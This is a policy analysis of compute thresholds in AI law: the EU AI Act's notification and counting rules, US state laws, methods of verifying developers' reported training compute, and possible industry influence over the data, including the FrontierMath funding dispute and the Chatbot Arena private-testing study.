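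The threshold then depends on one figure, the estimated compute of the largest training run. If the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of three, the correct threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, and the error would change the legal position of every other developer. Under a fixed threshold, a bad estimate of one model affects only that model. The company behind the largest run is also likely to have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies could time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold.

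They suggest following the general trend in large training runs instead, since a trend is more robust than a single model. But a threshold that follows a trend can rise above any training run that anyone can observe. Suppose the EU had started from 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when its lawmakers agreed on the AI Act, and raised the figure four- to fivefold every year. By December 2026 the threshold would be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the compute used in any training run on Epoch AI's list. Either the largest runs stopped growing at the old rate or companies stopped revealing them, and no one could tell which from a formula.

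A relative threshold also stops covering models as they age. If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, today's largest model will fall below a tenth of the compute of the largest run in about a year and a half. It will be no less dangerous unless defenses have improved. This matters a lot if the threshold is meant to make sure that anyone offering a model with a certain dangerous ability takes precautions, but little if the aim is to study the newest models closely and learn what is coming.

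Developers would also find it harder to plan. A company could begin a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a rival had released a larger model. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting the threshold once a year, at a tenth of the largest run known on a given date. California's Department of Technology could recommend such a rule in its yearly reports. It would have to explain how the rule fits the instruction to let developers know early whether the law covers them, and how outsiders could verify the size of the largest run.

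### How the forecasts enter the argument

The Center for Data Innovation, which criticizes fixed thresholds, cites Epoch AI's median projection of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, imposing a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it.

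Epoch AI's forecast that more models will exceed 10^26 is well supported, since even its conservative scenario has 61 above that level by 2030. The size of the increase is much less certain, with the forecast ranging from 61 to 528 models, but the Center for Data Innovation quotes only the median.

The number of models is also an imperfect measure of the burden. The totals are cumulative, so they include old models that their developers may have withdrawn. Laws place duties on developers, and neither forecast projects how many developers there will be. If ten companies train 200 models, each company can write one safety framework for all its models, although it would still have to publish a report for each model. The revenue tests in California and Illinois also exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, however many models pass 10^26.

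The Center for Data Innovation also complains that a compute threshold misses capable models. A developer can keep much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the compute by training a small model to imitate it (distillation) or by removing its less useful parts. Reasoning models raise the same problem because they use extra computation after training.

These two complaints call for opposite changes if the law keeps a compute threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer harmless models above it but more dangerous ones below. The forecasts bear only on the first problem, because they count models by compute without measuring what the models can do. A legislator who relied on them alone would see a steadily growing list of models and conclude that the threshold should rise. The best recent evidence on the second problem came from Anthropic's disclosure about its own models, and it points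 towards a lower threshold.

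## What must developers report to governments, and can it be checked?

Developers must give the European Commission a compute figure for any model above 10^25 FLOP that they offer in the EU. American state laws with a 10^26 threshold leave developers to work out whether they are covered. The US federal reporting duty ended in January 2025. Developers produce the figures that regulators receive, and no government yet has an independent system for measuring training compute.

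### Notifying the European Commission

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers often know before the model passes the threshold, because they reserve chips for large training runs well in advance. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore asks developers to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking its compute in case later training takes the model over it.

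The notice must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer arrived at it. Most leading developers publish less than this. But the Commission does not list the number of parameters, training tokens or chip-hours among the required contents, so its staff may not be able to redo the calculation from the notice alone.

The Commission may learn more when a developer contests its model's classification. It strongly advises the developer to include the model's size, the amount of training data, the training techniques and any actual or forecast test results. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer cannot win the challenge by citing its safety measures, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

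If a developer fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine, but it first has to find out about the model. According to its published answers to common questions, the Commission does not expect notices for models below 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wrongly calculates its total as 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore send no notice, and the Commission would have no figure to check.

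Some models that developers use only internally may also escape notification. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company uses only for research may meet neither condition, however much compute it took to train.

The Commission's other source is technical documentation, which developers of general-purpose models must keep up to date and give to its AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The documentation must include the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed, and these figures should be consistent with one another. For example, an H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so at 40 percent utilization a run of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 4.9 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone.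 A much lower meter reading would be a reason to question the reported figures.

That comparison works only if someone measured the energy. If developers do not know their energy use, the Commission lets them estimate it from their compute. The two figures will then agree even if the compute figure is wrong.

### Which operations count

As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives examples of compute that does and doesn't count, but says the list may change as methods change.

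| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Updating the model's parameters during reinforcement learning | Yes, as with any parameter update |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer then combines | Yes, for all of them |
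| Training a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research experiments whose only product is knowledge | No |

The rule on discarded data can add a lot to the compute a developer must report. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10.

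The rules for reinforcement learning are less clear, because the guidelines never mention it by name. The compute used to update the model's parameters plainly counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts at each task probably counts too, since those attempts contribute to its capabilities and resemble synthetic data, but the Commission does not state this explicitly.

Two developers with identical runs could report very different totals if only one counted the compute used to generate attempts. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on all of those tokens takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on only a tenth of the tokens, training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generation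 accounts for 77 percent.

The Commission adds up the compute of all the components in a combined model, which is stricter than Erben and colleagues' method of counting only the compute of the largest component.

Under the rule on imitation, by contrast, a developer that trains a small model on the answers of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has to count only the compute used to train the small model and, if the answers are not public, to generate them. The total can therefore be a poor measure of what the small model can do. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities.

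The Commission uses a narrower definition of training compute for the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. This definition covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which seems to exclude the generation of synthetic data. One model can therefore have two correct compute figures, and anyone adding reported figures to a shared dataset would have to record which definition each figure follows.

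### How accurate the figure must be

Developers may use any estimation method, as long as they judge the true figure to be within the margin set by the Commission, which is 30 percent of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which could be above or below the threshold.

A developer's estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP puts a model safely under the threshold, and one above about 1.4 × 10^25 puts it safely over. For an outside estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident", the uncertain range is wider, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Developers' figures should settle many cases that public estimates cannot, if the developers are honest and count the same things. When a developer's own estimate falls in the narrower uncertain range, the Commission expects a notice if the developer can foresee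 that its model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold.

The Commission describes the same two methods that Epoch AI uses, counting operations and counting chip-hours. It allows the short formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, only for some large dense models. It also requires developers to count all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision.

Developers are better placed to do the calculation because they can look up their actual utilization, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. Training an unnamed language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission's staff had to guess the utilization, so they assumed 50 percent and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the low end of Epoch AI's typical range, the answer would have been about 4 × 10^23.

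### When several releases are one model

The Commission treats every version that a company builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the company sells a later version under a new name. Epoch AI similarly counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. The Commission acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model. A list of product names is therefore a poor guide to how many notices the Commission should have received.

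The rule also affects when the duties begin. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that this transition period may cover a version released now if it comes from an older pre-training run. Most or all of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 presumably qualify for the later deadline, so the Commission's notices may not yet cover the models that outsiders know best.

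A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

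When a developer keeps its training compute secret, companies that modify its model can therefore take on legal duties sooner. A third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the substitute threshold. A company modifying a model of that size would take on the duties at a much lower level of compute if it couldn't estimate the original model's training compute than if it knew the figure. The Commission thinks few modifications so far are large enough to trigger the duties.

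### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No official list had been found by early December 2026, although one unofficial website claims that the Commission published one in May. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology site heise, reports that in September 2026 the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

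Even a complete list might not include compute figures. Article 52(6) does not mention them, and it requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. Outsiders could still compare a list of names with Epoch AI's estimates and look for models that appear in only one, but they could not tell from the list whether a model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or fifty times as much.

The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, so outsiders can check whether they comply. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Irish research group AIAL counted 39 summaries and identified about 20 models that seemed to lack one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If that count is right, about a third of the expected summaries were missing. Outsiders cannot count compute notices this way, because developers send them privately to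 the Commission.

### What American governments receive

Executive Order 14110 would have given the US government regular information on both models and hardware. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and operators of very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, combined with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

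The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump rescinded the order four months later. Ansari regards the order as proof that a government can run this kind of reporting system. That seems generous because the system barely started, and Ansari accepts that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate or complete.

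The states did not replace it. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these need not include a compute figure either.

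A developer therefore decides for itself whether its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it concludes that the model is below that threshold, it does not have to file its calculation or tell the state that it made one. New York and Illinois follow the same template and also appear to leave the decision to developers. None of the three states seems to have official counting rules as detailed as the Commission's, even though their definition also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

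Anthropic's co-founder recently stated on X that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, those models are not frontier models under California's definition, though Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold. California would have no reported figures to confirm which of Anthropic's models are covered, and the co-founder's post would be the best public evidence.

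State officials could still investigate a company they suspected of misclassifying a model, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, but both depend on someone noticing a problem first. Illinois's third-party audits, due from 2028, will not be enough to catch misclassified models, because a company that believes it is below the threshold has no reason to commission one.

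### Inspecting a developer's records

Inspecting records is the most direct way to check a reported figure. An inspector could apply both estimation methods to the developer's logs, using measured utilization instead of a guess, and see whether the results agree as closely as they do for Llama 3.1 405B. Invoices from a cloud company would add evidence that the developer did not produce.

An inspection of this kind could establish a known run's compute accurately enough to settle most disputes. It would be less able to show that the developer had declared every run that contributed to the model. To show that, the inspector would need records of all the work the company's chips did, including work that does not count toward the model's total.

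The EU has had the power to demand such records since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists powers to require documentation, evaluate models and order corrections. The AI Office prefers to start by talking with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If talks fail, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn.

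Access to the model is a weaker check on compute than access to the developer's records. An evaluator who can examine a model's parameters can count them, which gives one of the two quantities in the usual formula for training compute. But the evaluator can't tell from the finished model exactly how many tokens the developer used or how many attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning. Tests can show that a model is unusually capable for its reported compute, but the reason could be either better algorithms or a wrong figure.

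The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess risks, report incidents and protect their models. It is not publicly known whether the Office has asked anyone for training logs. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help because a developer's engineers are among the few people who would recognize a wrong compute figure.

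Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers doubt that the Office can check what it receives. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they point out that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The Office's legal power to request logs is of limited use unless it has staff who can interpret them.

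Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The AI Office has also sought experts' advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Both ideas are still proposals and neither is mainly about compute, but people working inside a company could check its reported compute figure against its systems during a training run.

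### Independent verifiers in California

California has taken another route, with a new framework for independent verifiers under SB 813 and a registry of AI auditors under AB 1405. Both concern checks on AI in general, not just compute. They could still help the state check compliance with a compute threshold without employing enough specialists to examine every developer's logs itself.

A verifier with access to training logs and cloud invoices could do the same calculation as a government inspector and confirm whether a model is above or below the 10^26 threshold. If it had only the developer's summary, it could check the arithmetic but not the inputs. A registry of auditors can let the public see who the auditors are and help the state keep track of them, but the listing does not show that a particular compute figure is right.

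Both measures are too new to have a record of checking compute figures. They would be more useful for checking them if California also required developers just below the threshold to have their totals verified, since that is where a mistake changes a company's duties.

### Measuring the hardware

Regulators could also gather evidence from the chips and buildings that developers use. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to do this and rated each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Ansari found that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary system all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

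Five of the methods are ways to monitor how developers use compute:

| Method | What it could establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | How many chip-hours a customer used with one provider | Deployable now |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether chips were training AI or doing other work | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who is behind a large rental | Near-term |
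| Power monitoring | Whether a site was running computation on a large scale | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations the chips performed | Needs research and development |

"Deployable" means that the technology works, even if no regulator uses it to check thresholds. Cloud companies already collect chip-hours, chip types and network use to bill their customers. But each company has this data only for its own customers, and many large developers also run their own data centers.

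Billing records are especially useful for showing that a model did not pass a compute threshold. An H100 running at full rated speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold, with 16-bit numbers, or 14 million hours with 8-bit numbers. If complete records showed that a developer had used only 10 million H100-hours for a model, that model could not have passed the threshold in either format. Showing that a model did pass it is harder, because the inspector also has to know the utilization and what the chips were doing.

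Software may help governments check what developers report. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Researchers got that result in cooperative conditions and have not systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who wants to hide a training run. A regulator could reasonably use such a tool to decide what to investigate, but 95 percent accuracy would be a weak basis for a fine.

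Power monitoring is even less precise. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. The 16,384 chips in the main setup for Llama 3.1 405B could draw about 11.5 megawatts, more than 75 times as much, before counting cooling and other equipment. A load that large is easy to see on a meter, but weather simulations and other scientific computing can look similar. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

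Chips that count their own operations would come closest to measuring training compute directly. H100 chips already have counters that engineers use to find faults and improve performance. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest option and suggests it for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate. A more secure design would put a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, but no working prototype of a secure meter exists.

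Secure meters would take between 18 months and 4 years to develop, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counting from the review's publication in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034 at the earliest. Ansari warns that these schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last much longer than the work would take.

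Even a perfect counter would overstate the legal figure, because it would include safety tests, failed experiments and operations that chips repeat to save memory, all of which the Commission excludes. Someone would have to use the developer's records to match the readings to particular jobs. The readings would still give an upper limit for the total and make it harder for a developer to understate it by a large amount.

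Ansari found that the methods most useful for an international treaty, including secure counters and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, are also the least developed. A state or the EU needs less proof because it can compel companies to produce documents and punish them for false ones. Billing records and power readings could therefore support an inspection without having to prove the reported compute figure on their own. For treaties, the review recommends hardware that reveals tampering over hardware that prevents it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals.

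### Chip sales and data centers

Outsiders can make rough checks without anyone's permission. They can use chip sales to estimate how much computing power a company could have, and satellite images of its data centers to estimate where that power is and when it came into use. Epoch AI already tracks chip clusters and data centers.

These methods can show whether a claimed training run was physically possible, but they are much less useful for determining how large it was. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40 percent utilization. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10^26 operations each, but the company might do none and use the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

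Even satellite images leave a wide range of estimates for the compute used to train a single model. Epoch AI's range of chip-days for GPT-4.5 implies about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization and 16-bit numbers. The whole range is above the American threshold, which would justify asking OpenAI for its records. It would not prove that the model was covered, because the same evidence cannot show that the whole cluster worked on that one run.

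## Could AI companies shape the data in their favour?

AI companies already shape the public data on training compute, mainly by choosing what to publish. There is no public evidence that any company has paid or pressed anyone to change a compute figure. But the conditions exist for capture, in which a public rule, or the data behind it, is bent towards the interests of those it regulates. A few companies hold the true figures, and some of them pay the organization that estimates those figures. The companies also take part in the debate over where the law should set its threshold.

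### Withholding figures and choosing which to reveal

Companies most often affect the data by withholding information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have an ordinary commercial reason to keep the details of their training runs secret, because rivals could learn from them. Nobody has shown that a company hid a figure to escape a law.

A law based on compute might not end this secrecy. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would use training compute to help decide which developers to regulate, but would not require them to include the compute figure in their published risk reports or system cards (descriptions of a model's tests and abilities). Independent evaluators could criticize a developer's risk report, but could not disclose confidential details such as a model's size or cost. These limits would protect trade secrets and may make developers more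 willing to give evaluators access, but they would also leave the public unable to check which models the law covers.

Companies also choose what to reveal and when. Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which supports the company's case for a lower threshold. The claim may well be true, but he did not give the figures for individual models that would have let others check it.

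A company could publish only the figures that make a threshold look too high or too low. Epoch AI would copy them into its database, which could then become skewed even though every reported figure in it was correct.

### Deciding what counts as compute

A company can lower a model's compute total under the law, without changing the training run, by persuading a regulator to exclude some of the operations. In the earlier example, where a developer trains on a tenth of its model's attempts at each task, excluding the compute used to generate those attempts would cut the total by 77 percent.

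So far, companies do not seem to have won exclusions like this in the EU or California. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Companies can have more influence when a proposal leaves the rules for counting compute until later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a policy blueprint from OpenAI and finds that it covers overriding state laws in far more detail than how to measure compute or define thresholds. Policymakers would have to write those rules, and they would probably ask developers for advice, because developers know best how their training works.

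Industry opposition has changed other parts of the law. Before California passed SB 53, legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the law's definitions by regulation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they also let developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing the assessments. Anthropic supported the bill, two technology trade groups opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended.

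### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented case of a company paying the organization that measures it involves FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI wanted hundreds of original problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and it had to pay mathematicians to write them. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms:

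- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI holds back for independent testing.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly.

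Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name the company but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

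Those details came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor who posts as Meemi published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI had asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email, but many did not know an AI company would receive their work. Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, said six contributors would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access, according to AI News' *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*.

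Some critics objected that mathematicians who thought they were helping outsiders measure AI had helped a company improve it. Others doubted OpenAI's score, since a company with the answers could train on them. It could also test many versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that scored highest, which would raise its score without training on the answers. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Meyer (2025), argued that nobody should take OpenAI seriously if it was not open about how it had used the information. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote of the benchmark's "collapse".

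Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied to Meemi's post: "We made a mistake." Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the work, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing, and a contributor answered that outsiders would have no obvious way to check a written promise either. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o3.

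Epoch AI's explanations were not fully consistent. In its later statement, Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it could have warned all of them without naming OpenAI. Besiroglu also wrote as if the held-back problems were ready for use, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said they were still being developed. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test.

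In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10 percent. This score is not directly comparable with the one OpenAI had advertised, because OpenAI had changed the model since December and Epoch AI used a different set of problems. Still, Epoch AI published a result well below its funder's.

Epoch AI has also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. The page for the hardest problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark to fix errors in 42 percent of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Ordinary mistakes may therefore have distorted the scores more than the funding did.

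Epoch AI is the sole owner of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer set of questions that mathematicians have not yet solved. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the set launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Epoch AI has dealt with the secrecy and, for new problems, the ownership, but it still gets money for its tests from a company whose models it tests.

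None of this involved the compute database. OpenAI's advantage came from seeing secret problems and answers, and no company can gain a similar advantage from a database that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists no payments from AI companies for compute estimates. But Epoch AI once let a company it measures decide when the public would learn about their relationship, and it explained the terms in full only after a contractor complained. Nothing suggests that a company has put similar pressure on Epoch AI over the database, but if one did, staff might delay an estimate or leave it out, which users would be less likely to notice than a wrong number.

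### Unequal access to a popular ranking

Companies can also benefit from a shared measure without funding it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking of AI models. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

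"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that the Arena's operator, LMArena, let a few developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher than others by chance. If chance gave the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the best of the 27 would score about 20 points too high on average.

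Developers also received very different amounts of data from users' questions and votes. The researchers estimated that OpenAI got 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable parameters got 29.7 percent combined. To find out how much the data helps, they trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When they raised the share from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

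LMArena disputed the findings. It said it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024, and that it is not unfair to other developers if one chooses to submit more models. It also said it lists scores only for publicly released models. It objected that the 112 percent gain came from a small test graded by another AI model, not from human votes.

The last objection is a good one, because the experiment does not show how far a model would rise in the Arena itself. The reply about private testing is weaker, because new votes after release can correct a lucky score but do not show the public how many versions a developer tried. Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena needs developers to keep submitting models.

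AI companies can shape the data by choosing what to publish. When Anthropic reveals that "most" of its models are below a threshold, or Meta publishes the best of many test results, outsiders see accurate information that the company has selected. However, a developer cannot get a lower compute figure by measuring the same training run repeatedly, as it might get a better test result by running more tests.

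### A small pool of experts

Companies may also gain influence by hiring the people who understand the data. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 guide to carrying out California's SB 53, lists 13 writers and 5 advisers. Five of these 18 people have moved to an AI company, a funder or a state agency since finishing their work on it:

| Person | Role | Affiliation during the work | Affiliation now |
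|---|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writer | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Adviser | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Writer | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writer | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | Writer | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |

People who worked on the same guide are now at companies that SB 53 regulates, at the agency that receives those companies' confidential risk summaries, and at Epoch AI's main funder. There is no sign that the prospect of a new job affected anyone's advice. But experts who hope to work for a company may hesitate to criticize it, and outsiders could rarely tell.

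The simplest explanation for these moves is that few people understand both AI training and regulation. The Carnegie guide points out that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. A regulator that hired nobody with ties to developers or their funders would struggle to find staff who could interpret a training log. Moves like Chen's also bring expertise into government.

Scarcity makes the job moves easier to understand, but it also makes a shared assumption more likely to go unquestioned. Carnegie's list at least lets readers see the connections. Anthropic's framework suggests cooling-off periods for evaluators who change jobs, but these would not cover people who compile compute data.

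### Anthropic, David Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

In 2026 the argument about capture centered on Anthropic's proposal for a federal threshold. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), the company had called California's threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models. Its June 2026 framework proposed a lower federal threshold of 10^25.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. On 30 November, Sacks argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small developers while rich laboratories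 could absorb the cost. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the threshold about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which would be roughly 10^27 FLOP.

The framework's text supports Anthropic. A developer would have duties only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt however much compute it used. Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* discussed a revenue limit of about $100 million, so the newer proposal would exempt more companies based on revenue.

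Sacks has a stronger case against the bill that Anthropic drafted. In October, after the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices as a version of the framework written as legislation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. But the draft defines a frontier developer differently, as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations. The $500 million revenue test applies only to a higher tier.

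| Text | Compute threshold | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, for every covered developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | 10^25 | $500 million in revenue, for the higher tier only |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties only |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | 10^26 | A revenue test even for ordinary frontier developers |

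Sacks wrote in October that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. The word "eventually" is fair, because more start-ups will be able to afford a run of 10^25 FLOP each year if computation keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of such a run at $7 million, which would have fallen to about $3.5 million by 2026 at the rate they assumed.

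"Most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend. Even Kumar and Manning's high estimate is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, and many developers have several models. The law could cover many more companies if it included those that fine-tune someone else's model. The draft might allow this, because its compute total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, is already above the threshold. How much this would burden small companies depends on which duties the lower tier carries. A revenue test for both tiers would remove most of the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft has one.

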